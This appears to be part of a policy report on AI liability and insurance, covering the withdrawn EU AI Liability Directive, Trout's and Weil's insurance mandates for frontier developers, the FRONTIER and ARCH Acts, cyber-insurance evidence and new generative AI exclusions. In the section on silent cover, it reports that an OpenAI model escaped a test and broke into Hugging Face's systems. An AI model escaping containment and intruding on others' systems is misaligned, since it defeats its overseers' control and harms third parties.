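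The federation also warned that insured operators would take too few precautions. Voluntary insurance carries the same moral hazard, and Shavell's work supports the warning only where insurers cannot observe how careful an operator is.

Identifying the operator is a more practical difficulty. Insurance Europe pointed out that motor insurers can consult vehicle registers, but no obvious register lists the operators of AI systems. In the impact assessment, the Commission had suggested presuming that the operator is the professional in whose name the product or service is registered. That would work for vehicles and other machines that already need registration, but for a hospital or warehouse that combines software from several suppliers, the law would first have to create a register.

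Finally, Insurance Europe wanted insurers to remain free to decide "what markets to enter and on what terms". This is reasonable from an insurer's side, because insurers cannot price a risk responsibly when the law dictates both whom they insure and on what terms. For a legislator, it again raises the problem Faure and Li warned about, that insurers become licensors. Insurers' freedom of contract is compatible with a duty to show financial security, but hard to combine with a duty that only an insurance policy can satisfy.

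Insurance Europe had an interest in the outcome, since its member associations represent companies that collect about 95% of European premiums. A mandate would bring those companies customers, so their opposition is some evidence that they doubted they could cover the risk profitably. But they also pay the claims, and they had reason to resist any law that restricted their use of exclusions. Insurance Europe also objected to the rules that would have made claims easier to prove, warning that more litigation would deter insurers from offering cover.

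### The reply from supporters of stricter rules

The Parliament's legal affairs committee was dissatisfied with the Commission's analysis and asked for a second assessment. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) found that the Commission had considered too few options and had shortened the cost-benefit analysis, particularly for strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, one neglected option was to combine strict liability with caps on damages. The Parliament's own 2020 draft had used that combination.

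Hacker proposed extending the directive to general-purpose models and other "high-impact" systems, and discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* summarises the arguments for and against strict liability. Strict liability would simplify compensation and make operators bear the costs they cause, but it might discourage small firms from using AI or encourage unfounded claims. The article criticises the study for not explaining how to balance these effects.

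Hacker (2022) would apply strict liability to high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. For systems such as credit scoring, which inevitably disadvantage some of the people they rank, he would go no further than presumptions that the defendant can rebut. Strict liability for every credit rejection would make little sense, and insurers would struggle to define an insured accident. This distinction would help anyone writing an annex.

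In his July 2025 study for the Parliament, Bertolini went further and judged both the proposed directive and the revised product liability rules inadequate for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. He wanted a single liable operator that would manage the risk through insurance and pass the cost on in its prices, as CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* explains. Identifying one operator would address part of the insurers' complaint, but insurers would still lack data and reinsurance. The operator could pass on the cost of a premium only if an insurer offered it a policy.

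### The withdrawal and what remains

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. It formalised the withdrawal with a notice in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records. The Commission added that it would consider whether to present a revised proposal or take another approach.

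France, Italy and Denmark were among the countries that criticised the proposed directive at a Council meeting in November 2024, according to press reports cited by MediaLaws. The Parliament was divided. Its legal affairs committee had planned to vote in January 2026, but its internal market committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in May 2025, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* timeline. The technology industry had also pressed for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

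Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have produced different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Nannini, in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, replies that the withdrawal leaves 27 national regimes in place, which is hardest on start-ups and small firms. This also affects insurers, because those selling AI cover across the EU have to assess each country's fault rules separately.

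The main new EU law on the subject is the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains. It covers software, including AI, and victims do not have to prove fault, but they must still show a defect. The directive does not require producers to insure, but it allows member states to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030 and report on the availability of product liability insurance, but it will learn little from this about operators who are not producers.

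The European Parliament's timeline lists no successor to the withdrawn proposal. A 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, listed in *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), is about simplifying how that act is implemented.

The gap is therefore widest for operators. The pedestrian in the earlier example can claim from the delivery robot's maker under the new product rules if the robot had a defect, but depends on national law if the robot worked properly and the delivery company used it carelessly. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether such claimants will be able to see the system's documentation, since the AI Act gives access only to public authorities. Even if the pedestrian proves the claim, they may receive no money if the company is insolvent. The Commission had recognised this danger, particularly with robotics start-ups.

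### What waiting can achieve

In 2022 there was a reasonable case for waiting, because it avoided requiring insurance before a market existed to supply it. But the European Commission admitted that if the existing rules left some victims without compensation, they would remain without it while officials collected data.

The case for waiting depended on having rules in force that made claims easier to prove. Those rules would have helped some victims immediately and brought more claims to court, where insurers could learn from them. The EU is still waiting, but the withdrawal removed both the rules and the monitoring programme that were supposed to make the wait worthwhile.

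Even those measures might not have produced the data. Victims who cannot prove a claim often do not bring one, so cases can be few because AI is safe or because people have given up. Many disputes end in confidential settlements. Firms without insurance add nothing to insurers' records, and those that buy it voluntarily may not be typical.

The Commission expected the lack of data to matter much less by the time of the review. Insurance Europe predicted that cover would instead become "even more complicated" to provide, because more kinds of AI would be on the market. If insurers are right, a legislator who waits for a mature market covering all AI may wait indefinitely.

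Waiting is most useful for risks that cause frequent, modest accidents. A thousand robot operators with a 1% yearly chance of a claim would produce about fifty claims in five years, enough for insurers to set a rough price. Five years of records provide little information about rare disasters. If a type of system has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there is a 97.5% chance that none will occur before the review. In that case, insurers would have no losses to learn from, and the Commission could judge the risk no better than it can now.

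## Reading the proposals for developers of frontier models

Proposals for frontier developers mainly address those rare disasters. Cristian Trout and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, have each designed a compulsory insurance scheme, but neither is a bill. Several American bills would instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, and others would make them hire outside safety checkers.

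A liability law determines who owes compensation, while an insurance mandate requires proof in advance that someone can pay it. Without a mandate, victims depend on whatever the developer owns. But a mandate only helps if developers can be held liable, because otherwise the insurer has nothing to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI makes this its main objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on a California report that had suggested insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

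### Trout's nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) bases his proposal on the American nuclear industry. He would make developers of frontier models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He leaves the exact test open, but suggests that it might include a minimum amount of damage, particular technical failures, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) and the type of target (such as critical infrastructure).

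Developers would be strictly liable, although they could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage. Liability would also be exclusive, so if a hospital used a model that caused a disaster, victims could claim only from the developer. Only the developer's insurer would then have to hold capital against the accident, whereas the Parliament's 2020 draft would have made two operators insure against the same loss. However, the hospital would have less reason to be careful. On this point, Trout relies on studies finding that operators can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous.

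Finally, Trout would cap the liability. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, and he would set the cap well above that limit and require them to insure. If the cap were $200 billion and insurance covered all of it, a developer with $50 billion in assets would pay a premium that reflected possible losses of up to four times its assets. He doubts a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

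He does not specify the cap or the amount of insurance, and the two could differ. If a law capped liability at $200 billion but required only $20 billion of cover, a developer worth $50 billion could still leave its victims $130 billion short. But covering the full $200 billion would cost $2 billion a year even if the annual premium were only 1% of the cover.

One of Trout's reasons for making insurance compulsory applies even to firms that could pay damages themselves. The developer that gets furthest ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, a form of the winner's curse. If insurance is compulsory, that developer must pay a yearly premium based on someone else's estimate of the danger.

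The 2024 paper names no authority to enforce the duty and has no rule for a developer that cannot find cover. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, as American nuclear insurers did, which would leave little or no competition. If the pool overcharged, the government could regulate its premiums or encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The government would also take on risks that no insurer could carry. A legislator who followed this plan would need the pool to exist before the duty began.

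In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes that if insurers refuse to provide cover, developers should first be invited to form a mutual, with a signal from the government that it would not attack the arrangement. If that failed, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory and more or less force insurers to sell it through a joint-underwriting company, a shared pool for risks that the ordinary market will not take. He expects this second option to lead to higher premiums and worse relations.

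The mandate in Trout's 2025 article also bars pure captives, because they are not independent enough to restrain their owners. The ban makes sense for safety, but during an insurance shortage it would remove an option that the Parliament's 2020 draft might have allowed.

### Weil's insurers in place of auditors

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) responds to a rival proposal in which the government licenses private "independent verification organisations" and each developer hires one to check its safety work. Weil expects developers to shop for a lenient verifier, and verifiers that want repeat business to oblige, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

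An insurer loses money if it charges a dangerous developer too low a premium. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers that needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Car insurers likewise fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

In his scheme, frontier developers would have to hold liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount and check that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly. Insurers would set premiums based on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer deploys its models. A developer whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give it a reason to disclose more about them, provided the insurer could interpret the information.

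Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), would trigger a fresh assessment. These reassessments answer the objection that AI changes too fast to insure, but a developer could need its insurer's agreement before each major step. Faure and Li's worry about insurers acting as licensors would then apply several times a year.

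Weil argues that the government can set a minimum sum without expert judgment about which models are safe. It would still have to judge how much harm they could do. In Shavell's model, the required sum determines which precautions are worth buying, so a legislator who sets it without estimating that harm also sets the level of care arbitrarily.

The mandate would apply only to what Weil calls the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. An insurer, like a developer, can lose no more than its capital. An insurer with $20 billion would lose the same amount in a $5 trillion catastrophe as in a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to reflect the difference in its premium. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

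For larger losses, he also suggests that all frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as nuclear operators do, or that the government could share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism. He would also let courts award punitive damages after near misses. An essay in Noema also favours punitive damages, because ordinary damages lose their effect once an award exceeds a company's assets and insurance.

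Suppose a careless practice leads to a hundred near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe. If a court awarded $10 billion for each near miss, the developer would bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe in amounts it might be able to pay.

Weil has no rule for a developer that no insurer will cover, and he regards an unaffordable premium as a sign that the system is working. His definition of the insurable layer also leaves the law's drafters to choose between a fixed and an adjustable minimum. If insurers withdrew, private capital could pay for less harm, so that layer would shrink. A statute with a fixed $5 billion minimum would still require the full amount. If a regulator could adjust the minimum to match available capacity, developers could keep operating, but they would carry less insurance as insurers became more alarmed.

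### Attaching insurance to the FRONTIER Act

Weil would add his mandate to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which already contains a system of licensed verifiers. The bill applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies. A "very large" developer has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years. Such a developer would have to retain a verifier, which would report at least every six months on how well the developer controls catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

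A developer that failed to retain a verifier could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers all nine sections and mentions no duty to insure and no new liability for developers. An insurer would therefore have to price claims under existing law, which is mostly state law and varies by state.

Weil thinks that "only an amendment" would be needed to connect insurance to this system. The amendment would have to be extensive, because section 5(q) makes a licensed verifier immune from all claims relating to a catastrophe that involves a model it has assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. An insurer that became the licensed verifier could argue that the immunity extended to claims on its own policy. If that argument succeeded, the insurer would keep the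 premium and pay nothing for the catastrophe it had insured. The immunity also conflicts with Weil's demand that insurers answer for false assessments.

A more workable amendment would require the developer to hold insurance and let the insurer choose the verifier, an arrangement Weil also allows for. The insurer would then owe the money under its policy, and the verifier could keep its immunity. This would also avoid a licensing problem. The bill licenses only organisations independent of the AI industry, and a mutual owned by the developers, which Trout prefers, would almost certainly not qualify.

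The amendment would also need a different threshold. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would not have to retain a verifier, although it would be far less able to pay for a disaster than the companies that would have to retain one. A mandate limited to "very large" developers would exclude the firms for which the judgment-proof argument is strongest.

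Under the bill, the duty to retain a verifier begins a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work. (A company that grows into the "very large" category later has at least 90 days.) This licensing condition would be worth adapting for any insurance mandate, because it would prevent the duty to insure from starting before anyone sold the policy. It would not help if insurers later left the market, because it applies only once.

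The bill was still at an early stage in September 2026. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A month later, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. OpenAI has endorsed the idea of outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But on 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills to come out of committee had reached the House floor.

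### Liability bills without a duty to insure

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures written by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It would not cap that liability or require anyone to hold insurance.

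Developers would probably want cover anyway, but the text would make it hard for insurers to sell. Deaths, injuries and property damage count towards the threshold for strict liability if they occur within any twelve months. Suppose a developer's models cause 60 deaths in March and 40 in November. The November accident brings the total to 100, so the developer becomes strictly liable for the March deaths too, although its insurer may have priced them as ordinary negligence claims. The Parliament's idea of listing AI systems retroactively had the same flaw.

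A developer that trains a model and one that substantially modifies it would be jointly and severally liable, as operators would be under the Parliament's draft. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of that model, including versions it had never seen.

Section 7(c) has a more serious drafting problem. It voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a developer against liability under the act. The bill's findings show that the clause is aimed at developers who push liability onto their business customers. But a liability insurance policy also requires someone else, the insurer, to indemnify and defend the developer. Read literally, the clause would make the liability impossible to insure. A court might well refuse to read it that way, but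 an insurer would want an explicit exception for insurance before selling a policy.

California has already moved away from liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts SB 1047, a liability bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards.

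Other states have focused more on verifiers, which assess the quality of a developer's precautions. According to Weil, Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. He also describes SB 813, a failed California bill that would have shielded approved developers from claims. A bill in the New York State Senate covers third parties that developers hire to check their compliance. Verification does not provide compensation if a developer's precautions fail.

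| | Trout's 2024 plan | Weil's plan | FRONTIER Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Academic proposal | Academic proposal | Bill in the US House | Model bill for states |
| Main duty | Insure | Insure | Retain a verifier | Pay for harm without proof of fault |
| Who bears it | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | "Very large" developers | Frontier developers |
| Harm it concerns | Critical AI Occurrences | Harms that private capital can pay for | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic harm |
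| Amount of cover | Open, with a cap on liability | A minimum that the government sets | None | None |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Government sets the minimum and supervises insurers | Federal and state attorneys general | Victims and state attorneys general |
| If nobody sells cover | Expects a pool or mutual, with the government taking uninsurable risks | No rule | No insurance duty | No insurance duty |

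### When insurers make developers safer

Both academic plans assume that insurers would reduce the risk as well as pay for it. According to Trout's 2025 article, insurance can reduce risk only where something was already making firms too careless. If a firm is already taking the right amount of care, the best an insurer can do is undo the moral hazard that its own policy creates.

Trout finds several such influences in frontier AI besides the judgment-proof problem. Developers are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. A disaster at one company could ruin the reputation of all of them, yet each would prefer the others to pay to prevent it. Each would also rather leave safety research to its rivals, because companies can copy each other's results.

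Suppose a new containment technique would cost $30 million to develop and would cut the expected liabilities of five developers by $10 million each. No developer would pay for it alone. Five insurers that each covered one developer would not pay for it either, unless they could agree to share the cost. But a single insurer covering all five would spend the $30 million because it would save $50 million in expected claims. A few insurers can also cooperate, as they did in car insurance. Trout notes that three companies with about 80% of the market found it easier to fund safety research together than millions of drivers would have.

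He therefore wants a narrow mandate that requires a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He wants a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, to provide this cover. He expects much less from a broad mandate for small amounts of cover.

The liability rule also matters, because an insurer may get better value from lawyers than from safety engineers if victims must prove fault. Trout gives the example of cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. To avoid this, he proposes no-fault liability for catastrophes. After American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved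 in those years, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to insurers.

Weil and Trout disagree about competition between insurers, and a legislator would have to choose between them. Weil expects competing insurers to price accurately because one that charges too much will lose the client, whereas a monopoly would not. Trout thinks competing insurers will underinvest in safety research and hesitate to impose strict conditions. He prefers a mutual, which raises a milder form of Weil's original complaint because the developers would own the body that judges them. But they would have reason to be strict with one another, because each would help pay for the others' disasters. Trout's precedent is a nuclear industry body that sends inspectors to member companies. When one company ignored its warnings, the body shared them with the company's board, which led to the removal of the chief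 executive.

### The evidence from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would do this work, because they did not do it for computer security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help the market for cyber insurance grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and offer discounts to firms that used them. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums mainly by a firm's revenue and industry, so better security earns little or no discount.

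Cyber insurers never got good data, partly because firms kept many attacks secret and attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply. They could have collected more detail about each incident, but some feared that their clients' opponents in court would obtain it.

Insurers also did not look closely at the systems they covered. They mostly sent out questionnaires, and a firm can truthfully report that it uses two-step logins even if it has forgotten to switch them on for some old accounts. Insurers competing for customers in a growing market would rather not pay for thorough technical inspections. Because so many clients depend on the same operating systems and cloud providers, insurers excluded some catastrophic attacks and limited how much cover they sold.

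Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because even its developers disagree on how to make their models safe. Insurers with no reliable measure of safety will use the size of the company instead. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require tests, audits and incident reports now. The US did not pass a federal law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, draw the opposite lesson from the same market, now worth $16.5 billion a year in the US, and predict that cover for AI will grow in a similar way. Both accounts can be right, since Sharkey and Abraham address whether firms can buy insurance, while Schwarcz and Wolff address whether it makes firms safer.

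In his reply, Trout concedes that AI changes too quickly for insurers to rely on past losses, and that the market will not work well without government help. But he thinks cyber insurers have begun to improve. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, and they have settled on a few protections they require. They can also test an AI model cheaply by attacking it, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

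He also argues that crude prices are better than none. Suppose two developers of the same size pay the same premium, but only one has spent $50 million on containment. The premium gives neither a reason to spend that money, but it rises if either doubles its operations, so it discourages reckless growth. That is a real benefit, but a tax on computing power would have much the same effect, and such a premium falls well short of Weil's promise that insurers would tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

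For catastrophes, Trout relies on the nuclear record. By the 1970s, insurers put the frequency of serious reactor incidents at about one in 400 years of operation, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' figure was roughly right, even though they had very little data. This is good evidence that insurers can judge the average danger of a new technology, but weaker evidence that they can rank individual companies. The comparison with AI is also limited because nuclear designs changed far more slowly than AI models do.

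Cyber insurance is a poor guide to a mandate like Trout's in one respect, because its premiums are so much smaller. An insurer cannot spend $50,000 inspecting a small business that pays $10,000 a year for cyber cover, but it can spend $5 million inspecting a frontier developer that pays $100 million, and should want to. A larger budget does not supply a reliable test of whether a model is safe, however, so the objection that nobody knows what to look for still applies. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence therefore counts most heavily against Weil's competing insurers and against any broad mandate. A specialist mutual for a few developers might do better, but no AI insurer of that kind has yet shown that it can.

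Both sides want developers to disclose more about their risks. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is the kind of information insurers lack. But it would require the government to restrict those reports to staff with a specific need to know. Insurers would get only anonymised totals in an annual report to Congress, starting in 2028, unless the amendment that made insurance compulsory also gave them access.

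## Checking whether insurers will sell the cover

These proposals can work only if insurers are selling suitable policies when the duty begins. A legislator can check this beforehand by finding out who sells the cover, which harms it includes, how much it pays, what it excludes and whether reinsurers support it. In 2026, a shop that uses a chatbot has some choice of policies, but the company that trained the chatbot's model cannot buy anywhere near enough cover for a catastrophe.

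Most businesses still rely on ordinary policies that do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and it may leave them owing money for AI accidents they never priced. According to *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, which the law firm Jones Day wrote for policyholders, general or product liability insurance often covers an accident with a driverless car, and employment practices insurance may cover a biased hiring tool.

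Silent cover is a poor basis for a mandate, because nobody knows whether it will pay until a court decides. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review with input from about 700 security chiefs then advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the case in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

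### What the new exclusions remove

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already written a broader exclusion.

| Exclusion | Policies it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
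| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (harm from goods sold or work finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary liability | Claims from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. If the insurer has attached CG 40 47 to the shop's general liability policy, the policy will not pay. If it has attached CG 40 48 instead, the policy can still pay for her injury, but not for a claim that the chatbot defamed someone. CG 35 08 matters more to manufacturers, such as the maker of a talking toy.

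All three ISO forms define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition probably doesn't include a delivery robot that only detects obstacles and steers around them, although "responses" is vague. It is more likely to include a robot that plans its route with a language model. An exclusion aimed at chatbots could therefore leave a street robot's operator without cover for injuries.

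Berkley's exclusion does not affect a pedestrian's claim under the operator's general liability policy, because Berkley wrote it for policies that mainly pay for financial losses. The exclusion's definition of AI does include the robot. It follows the AI Act's definition almost word for word and covers any system that infers how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A legislator who read only the definition would therefore overestimate how much injury cover insurers had withdrawn.

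Critics most dislike the phrase "actual or alleged" in Berkley's wording. CSIS objects that a claimant could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. Jones Day points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and in the policyholder's favour. No leading case has yet tested either view on an AI exclusion.

A policy with CG 40 47 attached would satisfy a mandate that required only "liability insurance", even though it would pay nothing to the chatbot's victim. The law would therefore have to name the harms that the policy must cover, and some insurers might then refuse to sell it. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that underwriters without exclusions "might just walk away from the risk".

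### From a filing to a policy

An American insurer usually files new wording with state regulators, gets their approval where required, and then decides which customers' policies to add it to. News reports about the AI exclusions often don't distinguish between these steps.

More than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026, mostly using the ISO forms, according to CSIS. The filers included Chubb, Travelers and Tokio Marine. AIG also filed because it wanted the option of an exclusion, but it has said it has no current plans to use it.

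The most repeated figure is that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to drop AI coverage. It comes from *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, which the technology news site The Information published on 23 April 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* links the figure to requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers about general liability policies, and adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS describes it as the approval rate for insurers' requests in general.

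Neither account gives the number of requests. A group whose ten subsidiaries each filed in forty states would make 400 requests, so a few large companies could have made most of them. The figure also measures only how regulators responded, and an approved exclusion reduces cover only if an insurer adds it to a policy.

Much less is known about actual use. The ISO exclusions began to take effect in January, but in July Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though this would become visible only as customers renewed their policies. She also thought some insurers would hold back, because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell, and that others would cover AI for an extra premium. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells the replacement cover, predicted that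 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately.

A second figure of 80%, which measures something different, comes from a grid published in October 2025 by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body. The grid sets 14 AI risks against eight types of business insurance. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 boxes as "excluded" and calls the grid a map of what is not covered. That count doesn't show how many risks are uninsured, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. If each of the 14 risks were fully covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 boxes would still read "excluded". The other boxes are more useful, because they show that general and product liability policies still covered injuries and property damage from AI defects in October 2025. Those are the main harms addressed in the Parliament's 2020 draft, and CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 allow insurers to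 remove that cover.

State filings show what cover insurers are allowed to remove. To find out what they have actually removed, a legislator needs a sample of renewed policies from the kind of firm that would have to buy insurance.

### Who sells AI cover

Several companies now sell policies that expressly cover AI. PYMNTS reports limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

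The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, is at the top of that range, offering up to $50 million. The customer's AI agents must first meet the company's own safety standard, and outside testers check them every quarter. Armilla offers up to $25 million for losses from AI errors and breaches of regulation, with money from the Lloyd's underwriters Chaucer and Axis Capital. CFC, a specialist insurer in London, wrote AI into seven of its existing products in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they manage AI before agreeing to cover them.

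These products cover different harms, and some would be useless for a mandate. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Like the guarantee the Commission cited in 2022, it does not compensate an injured bystander. Testudo's policy is closer to what a mandate needs, since it covers injuries and property damage from relying on AI output or interacting with it. It is uncertain whether a pedestrian hit by a robot "interacts" with its output. The policy is also claims-made, so it does not cover claims made after it lapses.

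A count of AI insurers would include both Testudo and AXA XL, although they serve different customers. Testudo sells to companies that use other people's AI. It will not cover developers of generative models, or firms that adapt those models to make their own products. AXA XL, a large insurer, added cover to its cyber policies in 2024 for businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for those that use outside services such as ChatGPT.

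Prices provide some evidence too. PYMNTS does not report which premiums buy which limits, but if $500,000 bought the full $50 million, the rate on line (premium divided by limit) would be 1%. That would pay for one total loss a century, with nothing left for expenses or capital. Insurers selling at such a price either consider large claims very unlikely or are accepting low premiums to win customers in a new market. Premiums set low to win customers tend to rise sharply after the first bad year, and a mandate would then prevent customers from dropping the cover.

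A limit for one customer is also a poor guide to how much cover insurers can sell in total. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $1 billion on a single event, and all its customers use the same model. It can sell only twenty policies of $50 million, because one fault in the model could lead to full claims on all of them. It could sell more if reinsurers were willing to take losses from the same fault. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, has said the industry could bear one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

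The number of brands can also be misleading. Armilla, for example, sells policies backed by Chaucer and Axis. If three start-ups depended on the same underwriters, all three could disappear from the market when one underwriter withdrew. A regulator should ask each seller who supplies its capital, how much those backers would lose on one shared fault, whether their reinsurance contracts exclude AI, and when those contracts end.

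In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that the market could not evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to the strongest ones and most models now get top marks on the public tests. CSIS quotes it as saying that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Insurers add a loading to the premium for that uncertainty.

### What frontier developers have bought

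The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. Semafor notes that the newspaper's sources disputed the amount. No larger policy for AI liability at a frontier developer has been reported, so $300 million is the best available estimate of the most a developer has bought. Kalinich said at the time that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies like OpenAI.

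Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used for training, the largest copyright settlement in history according to EconoFact. That is five times the upper figure for OpenAI's cover. Semafor reports that only some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. CSIS may therefore overstate the case when it describes Anthropic as paying from its own balance sheet.

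The settlement matters for the proposed mandates, even though none is mainly about copyright, because a policy often has one limit for all claims in a year. If OpenAI had used its $300 million of cover on authors' claims in March, it would have none left for people injured in November. A mandate for physical harm needs a limit that other claims cannot use up.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned stock market listing. In it, the company acknowledges that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It adds that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses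 Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers also notes the rising cost of directors' insurance and uncapped promises to compensate others.

Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of, so Anthropic's warning is weak evidence about what insurers would refuse. It is better evidence that the company does not consider itself fully insured. The warning is also consistent with what Kalinich says, but he has a commercial reason to want insurers to sell more cover.

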